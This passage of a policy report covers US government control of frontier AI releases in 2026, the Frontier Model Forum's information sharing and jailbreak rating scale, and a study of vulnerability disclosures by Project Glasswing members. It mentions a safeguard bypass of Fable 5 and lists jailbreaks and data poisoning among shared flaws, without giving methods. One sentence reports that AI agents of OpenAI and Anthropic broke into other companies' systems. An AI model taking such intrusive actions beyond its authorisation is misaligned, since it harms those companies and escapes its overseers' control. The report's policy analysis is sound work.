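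Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings after Anthropic showed them to her. She said that the prompts were of a kind that defenders need and were "not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of the flaws, a detail missing from its first statement. But Anthropic had also tested older models on the same tasks, and every model it tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and cheaper models.

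Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, although other researchers could repeat the test. If the result holds, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Officials could still reasonably worry that a technique that unlocked minor abilities would lead to one that unlocked more dangerous ones, and nobody could rule that out in an afternoon.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by that Sunday, but the first talks ended in an impasse. They also report that Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept a low profile, which people familiar with the talks said had reduced friction.

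On 26 June Lutnick exempted the more than 100 US institutions on his list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption left out Project Glasswing's many foreign members. It did cover the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The public still could not use Fable 5. The German broadcaster DW noted that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations.

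On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, covers every kind of export, including those to foreigners inside the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

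Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and would quickly tell officials about significant bypasses. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research, take part in the clearinghouse and help develop a common industry standard. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted ordinary coding work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

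Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July, but restoring Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing took longer. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply any member, yet it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government over which domestic and international partners would regain access. The government therefore still influenced the member list after the legal order behind that influence had ended.

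### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter was as broad as the one to Anthropic, which covered every foreign national in the world.

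Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds assume an export, which is the weakest point in the government's case. Customers of a hosted model only exchange text with it and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and this provision would be unnecessary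 if the department already had that power.

Lawyers also doubted that a model counts as controlled "technology". The statute defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify such an item. A 2025 rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, had covered model weights, the numbers someone would need to copy to run a model. It did not cover answers from a model running on someone else's computer.

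The military-intelligence rule fits the facts better in one respect. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing their use by foreign intelligence services. But the rule applies to named countries, while Lutnick's letter also stopped Canadians and Britons from using the models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised a free-speech problem, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

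On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington, D.C., over the order that had cut off its developers in Canada from Fable 5. It asked the judge to set the order aside (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). Legion called the harm "existential", because a company that falls behind during a suspension may not catch up. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

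Legion dropped its suit after the government rescinded the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026). The suit therefore ended without settling whether access to a hosted model is an export. If the department sent another such letter, the recipient would have to argue the question from the beginning, with its models already off the market.

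### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was nearly ready when the government shut down Anthropic's model. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, The Information reported. Two White House offices had made the request, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

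About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, all with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which suggested that officials had only received a list. Altman was blunter in a memo to staff, writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), which cites The Information.

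OpenAI both agreed to the arrangement and criticised it in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. The company wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. It also called the limited preview the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

The restriction was brief. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. But the episode left companies unsure whom they had to satisfy. The White House had made the request to OpenAI, the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic, and the framework that the June order called for did not yet exist.

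### A clearinghouse, a framework and a list nobody could read

On 17 July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the latest frontier models. According to CNBC, Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices through Project Glasswing and Daybreak, often favouring major business customers. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, called companies' participation voluntary.

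CNBC's report and the official's denial can both be accurate, because CNBC's sources described control over who gets a model early, while the official denied control over whether a company may release it. In June, however, the government had exercised both kinds of control, since OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public until officials agreed to a wider launch.

That same week the White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Gold Eagle would have authority to decide which partners get new models. The executive order gives it no such authority, only the job of coordinating work on software flaws. The report of that authority rests on one unnamed person, so it is weaker evidence than the GPT-5.6 episode, which the developer itself described.

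The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and presented it to industry at the White House on 4 August, but did not plan to publish it. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings and spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework covers closed frontier models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. During the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who opened them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final release.

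The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them after release. That exemption is practical, since a developer cannot take back published weights. It also means a Chinese open-weight model would avoid the review that an American closed model with the same abilities would face.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the briefing and agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller developers complained that they could not read the rules. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Developers that know roughly what triggers a review can plan their releases around it, while others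 may not learn that they face one until officials contact them.

Organisations that wanted early access were no better informed. *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, published by The Information, described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of "the hottest tickets in corporate America", but reported that companies did not know how it worked. Axios could not establish in August whether any foreign government would qualify. That uncertainty mattered a great deal to members of an access programme such as Project Glasswing, because many of them were outside the United States and the June list had excluded all foreign institutions.

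### How things stand in December 2026

The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. No public list of trusted partners has appeared either, so the annex of 26 June, now five months old, remains the clearest evidence of whom the government has approved.

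The government has a different degree of influence over each kind of decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to Anthropic's two lower cyber tiers and to Daybreak | The developer | None announced for ordinary applications |
| Entry to Anthropic's Specialized Access | Anthropic, with the US government | Joint review of each new applicant |
| Early access to a covered frontier model | The developer and the government together | Part of the August framework; criteria unpublished |
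| Public release of a covered frontier model | The developer, according to the White House | Up to 30 days' access beforehand; GPT-5.6 waited for officials' agreement |
| Release of an open-weight model | The developer | Outside the framework |

The Commerce Department still has the option to restrict Mythos and Fable again. Administration officials also continue to meet with the largest developers. On 3 December they discussed deadlines for outside audits and internal controls with companies that had signed the White House's September AI accord, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

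### Cooperation or licensing in practice?

The administration can defend its role by citing the order and developers' statements. The order rules out a licensing requirement, the review lasts no more than 30 days, and no law compels a company to take part. OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). The export controls came from a separate law and lasted 18 days. Officials also had grounds for concern, since Anthropic had warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general sale. In late June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

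An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have created a mandatory scheme by order without a statute, because the courts would have stopped him. The order therefore had to be voluntary whatever the administration wanted, which makes the word "voluntary" weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. The argument also works in the administration's favour, because a company that officials tried to coerce could go to court. The practical value of that protection depends on companies being willing to sue the government that reviews their next model.

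The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case for calling this licensing. The think tank concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It treats the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The paper's author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October article in Lawfare, so the two are one critic's view, but people with quite different politics agree with him. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer recalls predicting in early June that the order would create an involuntary approval regime, and considers the prediction confirmed. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, called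 an earlier White House intervention over Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", as quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

Officials need not threaten developers to get them to delay a release, because the risk of a shutdown order can be reason enough. GPT-5.6 stayed in limited preview for 12 days before the reported go-ahead, and Fable 5 was off the market for about 19. As a rough calculation, if a developer loses as much from a day's delay as from a day's shutdown, it should accept the delay whenever it thinks the chance of a shutdown order if it refuses is above 12/19, or 63%. If it loses three times as much from a day's shutdown, because customers have already built the model into their work, the threshold falls to 12/57, or about 21%. A developer that had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models in an evening might well have put the risk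 higher than that.

Refusing the government had already brought penalties in another dispute. Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. In late August federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reported her finding that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. The government was expected to contest the ruling, which concerned the Pentagon's measures and not the export order. The case supports the critics' point that developers are penalised for refusing the government, but it also shows that a developer can win in court, in this instance about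 five months after suing.

The strongest evidence against the critics would be a developer that declined a review, released a covered model and faced no consequences. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried this in the summer of 2026. The closest case is Fable 5, which Anthropic released before the framework existed, though US officials had helped test its safeguards. The government forced it off the market three days later. For the few American companies with models at that level, the arrangement worked like licensing in June and July, whatever its legal form. It is harder to tell whether this has been true since August, because so little is public about how the framework operates.

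In one way it is worse for companies than a licensing law, which would normally set out what an applicant must show, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. Instead, developers got a 90-minute deadline in one case and a request from two White House offices in the other. The secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. Conner's example is a president who names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders have no list to check.

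Secrecy may also make the models less safe. Ben Murphy, of the think tank Institute for Progress, warned after the June order that developers might tell the government less about weaknesses in their models, because Anthropic's openness seemed to have counted against it. They might also keep more models to themselves.

Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos, and he asks Congress for a temporary power to restrict frontier models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic takes a similar position. On the night it shut down Fable 5, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. It has since called for regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer.

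## Bodies that developers run together, and their influence on standards

If Congress passes the kind of law Anthropic wants, somebody will have to write the technical parts, including what counts as a dangerous ability, how to test for one, and how serious it is when a user gets past the safeguards. The largest developers have been drafting answers together since 2023, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, so an official who needs wording quickly is likely to find their drafts first.

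### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director listed the same six members in his June testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). All six are American. xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia are not members.

The Frontier Model Forum has a policy against lobbying, though US law allows trade associations to lobby. Each member has one seat on its operating board. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) names the six people who held those seats in December 2025: Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. Four of them have job titles in policy or public affairs. The technical work happens in working groups,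 where members' staff meet outside experts.

No outsider sits on the Frontier Model Forum's board. Its founding announcement, as Anthropic published it, promised an advisory board to help guide the Forum's strategy. In September 2024 the Forum still described the advisory board as a future body, with members from academia and civil society. Its December 2025 annual report lists no advisers.

An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and that it supports outside safety research, including third-party evaluations. Small laboratories don't meet the scale requirement. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, members must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. A developer that considers the risks exaggerated would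 have to change its public position to join.

Money is a lesser obstacle. The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If all the 2025 revenue came from member fees, six members paid an average of $500,000 each. Between 55% and 61% of spending in the two years went on programmes, and most of the rest on administration.

The Forum funds research through a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the four founders set up in late 2023 with philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on laboratory problems in virus research, which the non-profit SecureBio built to measure how much practical help a model could give.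 AI companies, regulators and academics can use the test.

The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. The Forum now manages grants meant to enable independent evaluation of its own members' models.

Anyone can read the Forum's briefs and technical reports, but non-members cannot join its private exchange of information about threats. In February 2026, the Forum said it was also preparing tools too sensitive to publish.

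### What members tell one another

All the members signed an agreement on sharing information, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025 after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- Flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (slipping corrupt examples into a model's training data).
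- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. If OpenAI sent Google DeepMind a prompt that made an OpenAI model explain how to produce a nerve agent, Google DeepMind could test its own models with the prompt, improve its safeguards, or generate artificial training examples to fix the weakness. It could not use the prompt to make its models more capable in general.

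The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum mentions no duty to share any particular finding, and no penalty for withholding one, in its public accounts of the agreement.

Little is known about what members have shared. Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum helped alert researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's misuse reports. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* said members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It added that the Forum had used the exchange to write guidance and build test sets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but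 described none of them and gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether members exchange a few items a year or hundreds.

The dispute over Fable 5 was an obvious case for using the agreement. Amazon, which found the bypass, and Anthropic had both signed it, and jailbreaks are the first example on the Forum's list. It is unclear whether the finding went through the Forum. Either way, the agreement did not keep the matter between the two companies.

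The best-documented exchange concerns the copying of models. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts at adversarial distillation. The Forum's 23 February brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), uses the term for distillation by covert or indirect means, often in breach of the model developer's terms of use. Authorised distillation, such as a company shrinking its own model, is common and useful.

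Distillation falls under the agreement if a distiller using false accounts counts as a threat actor, since members may use shared information to detect unauthorised access. Distillation also costs members sales, so they have both safety and commercial reasons to counter it. The law is unsettled too. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said it would help most with distillation.

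### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 developers made a second set of joint promises, this time with President Trump, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Six executives signed the accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

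Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the Forum's six members, are therefore outside the accord, while xAI and Nvidia are among its six signatories but do not belong to the Forum. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so xAI and Nvidia gained a place in that work without meeting the Forum's conditions.

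The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and making sure models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

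Nobody can enforce the accord directly. Trump called it "morally binding", and Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* found the document thin on details. The signatories hire their own auditors, and the published terms include no test that a model must pass. However, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has long treated broken public promises as deception, so a company that signed the accord and ignored it may run some legal risk.

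On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and agreed on deadlines. CNA reported that by 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a first board committee review. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would most naturally audit against. The White House did not say whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write its own.

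The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If the voluntary steps do become mandatory, the minimum standards the companies write this winter will be the obvious starting point for the rules.

### From one company's draft to a shared scale

Members begin to influence a standard by writing its first draft. Turning a vague worry into a definition or a scoring method takes data from real attacks and staff who know the models, and developers have more of both than most governments. For example, one scale for rating jailbreaks began as a company's draft and became an industry text.

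In early July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that it was developing with its Glasswing partners. It wrote that no agreed scale existed and that one would let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. The draft scores each jailbreak on four questions and adds the scores to reach a level from 0 to 4. An assessor may then raise the level but not lower it.

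By late November the Frontier Model Forum had released its own version and opened it for comment until 21 December (*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). The categories in the two versions match closely.

| Question | Anthropic's draft, July | Forum's Version 1.0, November |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker can already do? | Capability gain | Capability gain |
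| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily can someone put it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can someone find it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

Five members, all except Meta, praised the scale in the announcement. Hart Rossman, Amazon Web Services' security chief, said there had previously been no agreed method for judging how serious a bypass was. The Forum will consult its members as it reviews comments, and it still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly.

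Under Anthropic's draft criteria, a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do with public tools gets level 0, and the scoring stops there. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it gets level 0 today because every scanner detects it.

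The bypass that led the government to shut down Fable 5 would probably also have scored zero on the scale Anthropic drafted, if the company was right that its older models could do what the bypass unlocked. The criterion is sensible, because a bypass that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But a minor bypass can lead to a more dangerous one, and a score based on what it has unlocked so far reflects that risk only if an assessor chooses to raise the level.

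### Tracing the wording into official texts

The Frontier Model Forum regularly offers its texts to the US government. By September 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and five formal responses to US government requests or drafts. The Forum was a founding member of the consortium that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, set up in February 2024. In September 2025 it commented on a draft testing standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) draws on what the Forum calls the consensus developed in its own reports.

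The clearest example of influence on law is the "frontier AI framework", a document in which a developer sets out which abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do when a model has them. Companies invented these documents, and Anthropic published its first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one. The Frontier Model Forum counted 12 developers that had done so by April 2025. It then published reports on capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments, the last of them in August.

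In September 2025 California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, their thresholds, mitigations and use of third parties to assess risks. A Forum report had used the phrase in its title three months earlier, but Meta had already given its own framework that title in February, and the Seoul commitments covered much the same subjects. The law therefore clearly drew on developers' work, but it is unclear whether it drew on the Forum's in particular. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for a similar document called a "Safety and Security Framework".

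Another clause of the California act gives the Forum more lasting influence. Each developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Publishing such practices is one of the Forum's main jobs, so when it revises its guidance, it also changes what a Californian developer may cite as good practice, without a vote in the legislature. The effect is modest, since a developer has to explain its approach but need not follow any particular text.

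A federal example offers weaker evidence of influence. On 23 April 2026, two months to the day after the Forum's brief on adversarial distillation, the White House issued a memorandum on the subject, using the same term. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises the memorandum as describing "industrial-scale" campaigns, a phrase Anthropic had used in February. The timing suggests borrowing but does not prove it, because OpenAI had written directly to a House committee about distillation, and Google had published its own report, before the Forum's brief came out. Officials' wording also varied. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a House bill, advanced the day before the memorandum, that would require assessments of "model extraction attacks". The memorandum also blames entities mainly based in China,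 whereas the Forum's brief names no country.

INCITS, a committee that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits to write standards for information technology, has a project called *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. In ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Meserole said the standard would keep risk management in step with the technology. The Forum's reports cover the same subject, and it describes contributing to standards as a priority. As of June the standard was still a project, but if INCITS finishes the text, it could become a national standard of the kind that developers must take into account under California's act.

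### Friendly forums and credible ones

Developers can choose where to develop a standard: in their own policies, in the Forum, in an open committee such as INCITS, or with the government. In 2006 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole published a model of this choice, known as forum shopping. A sponsor wants users to adopt its technology and needs a body to certify it. A friendly forum approves almost anything, so its approval persuades fewer people than that of a strict forum, which is more likely to refuse. The sponsor therefore picks the friendliest forum whose approval will still convince users.

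In a simplified version, let a be what users think the proposal is worth before anyone certifies it, which is negative if they are doubtful. Let c be the value of any concession the sponsor makes to them, and b the proposal's hidden quality, which the forum can see and users can't. A forum approves the proposal if b is at least t, its pass mark, and friendly forums have low ones. Users adopt an approved proposal if

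a + c + E[b | b ≥ t] ≥ 0

where the last term is the average quality of proposals that pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. The average quality of those that pass is (t + 10)/2, so the lowest pass mark that still convinces users is t = −10 − 2(a + c).

| Users' starting view (a) | Concession (c) | Lowest convincing pass mark (t) | Chance of approval |
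|---|---|---|---|
| −2, mildly doubtful | 0 | −6 | 80% |
| −6, very doubtful | 0 | 2 | 40% |
| −6, very doubtful | 4 | −6 | 80% |

When users doubt a standard, its sponsor has to accept a stricter forum or make more concessions. For AI safety standards, the users are mainly regulators and large customers, and a concession might be letting outsiders audit the company. Events in 2026 fit the model fairly well. After a summer of incidents, the developers who signed the accord offered outside audits, and the Forum invited public comment on its jailbreak scale.

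Lerner and Tirole's model, however, assumes that users know how friendly each forum is and can do without the standard. Neither may be true of a state legislator with two staff members and a bill to finish. The only alternative to the industry's text may be no text, in which case even a friendly forum's version can be adopted. The model also assumes that users are themselves harmed by adopting a bad standard, whereas much of the harm from a weak safety standard would fall on people who had no part in choosing it.

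### Useful expertise or self-regulation by incumbents?

Meserole told Congress that he had joined the Forum because the public needs trusted channels through which companies can share what they know about frontier models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), whose authors include people from the Standards Council of Canada and the Safe AI Forum, offers some independent support for the value of that knowledge. It compares company frameworks with international risk-management standards and credits the frameworks with concrete mechanisms, such as capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation. A standards committee starting from nothing would have taken longer to produce these mechanisms.

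This expert advice also reflects a point of view. In the same testimony, Meserole said that the latest models' cyber abilities were on trend and should not have surprised anyone. He cited a forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would reach 87% by early 2026, compared with Mythos Preview's 93%. But SWE-bench measures ordinary programming, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend on the security benchmarks that Epoch AI combined. Meserole also said he would not advocate specific policies, yet he advised Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's, rather than create new ones.

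The Forum's advice on incident reporting shows the same mixture of sound reasoning and self-interest. Its May brief recommended that regulators define reportable incidents narrowly, with input from the companies that would have to report them, and that they not require companies to report just because they have joined a sharing scheme. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since companies that fear penalties will tell one another less, and a flood of trivial reports can hide serious ones. But the advice would suit the Forum's members even without these benefits.

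Critics of self-regulation want different things. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for enforceable federal rules. The group says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. It adds that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. California's act, for example, requires a company to publish its framework but lets the company decide how demanding it is. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson worries instead that companies could use safety concerns to win new rules that act as a "moat" against competitors.

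The Forum requires members to have a track record of safety, so a member that seriously weakened its commitments should at least risk expulsion. The three leading developers are presumably OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all founding members, and the Forum had the same six members in June 2026 as in May 2024. This suggests that either the Forum does not share the advocates' view of what its members did, or its conditions matter mainly when a company joins.

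## What early access did for members' security

The Frontier Model Forum's members keep their exchanges private, so outsiders can't tell whether sharing has made anyone safer. Project Glasswing is easier to check, because software vendors publish many of the flaws they fix as CVE entries, which give the date, the product and often the finder's name. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used these entries to compare the programme's first members with companies that could not join. He found that members published more than twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have and fixed them no more slowly, but he found no fall in the number of flaws that attackers used against them.

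### Comparing members with barred firms

The study, dated November 2026, covers 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Mosk counts 13 firms as members: the twelve launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which he treats as joining in May. His main comparison group is 267 Chinese vendors, which could not use any of Anthropic's models after September 2025.

A rise in members' counts after April would prove little by itself, since researchers everywhere were getting better tools. Mosk therefore uses difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change at firms with access and removes the change at firms without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member published 30 flaws a month before the launch and 66 after it, while a Chinese firm went from 10 to 11. The member's count grew 2.2 times and the Chinese firm's 1.1 times, so the method credits access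 with a doubling (2.2/1.1 = 2). In the study this becomes an equation:

log(1 + N) = the firm's usual level + the change common to all firms that month + β × access

N is the number of flaws published in a month for a firm's products. Access equals 1 for members once they have the model and 0 otherwise. Mosk adds 1 to N because many firms have months with no published flaws, and zero has no logarithm. The proportional rise in N due to access is roughly e^β − 1.

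Using data from the six months on either side of the launch, Mosk estimated that access increased members' published flaws by about 120% (β = 0.784, 95% confidence interval 46% to 229%). The average member had 29 published flaws a month before the launch, so access added about 36 a month.

The method assumes that, without Project Glasswing, members' counts would have grown at the same rate as Chinese firms' counts. Nobody can observe that directly, but Mosk checked for evidence against the assumption. The two groups did not diverge significantly before members had the model. When he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the estimated effect was close to zero. The rise began in March 2026, when launch partners were already using Mythos Preview.

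The averages hide large differences between firms.

| Firm | Group in the study | Flaws a month, Jan 2024 to Mar 2026 | Apr to May 2026 | Jun to Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Member | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Microsoft | Member | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| IBM | Member | 47.7 | 49.0 | 243.8 |
| Apple | Member | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Linux Foundation | Member | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Oracle | Large non-Chinese | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
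| Adobe | Large non-Chinese | 64.1 | 52.5 | 143.8 |
| Intel | Large non-Chinese | 25.5 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| Cloudflare | Large non-Chinese | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Members' average rose from 29 to 116 flaws a month, mostly because of Google and Microsoft. The main estimate is lower because it uses logarithms, which give every firm's percentage growth the same weight. With a method that gives more weight to firms with many flaws, Mosk found a tripling.

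### What kind of flaws, and who found them

Among published flaws, serious ones rose most. High-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, an increase of about 23 per member each month. Flaws that an attacker could use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as memory errors, which AI systems find most easily because a crash confirms them.

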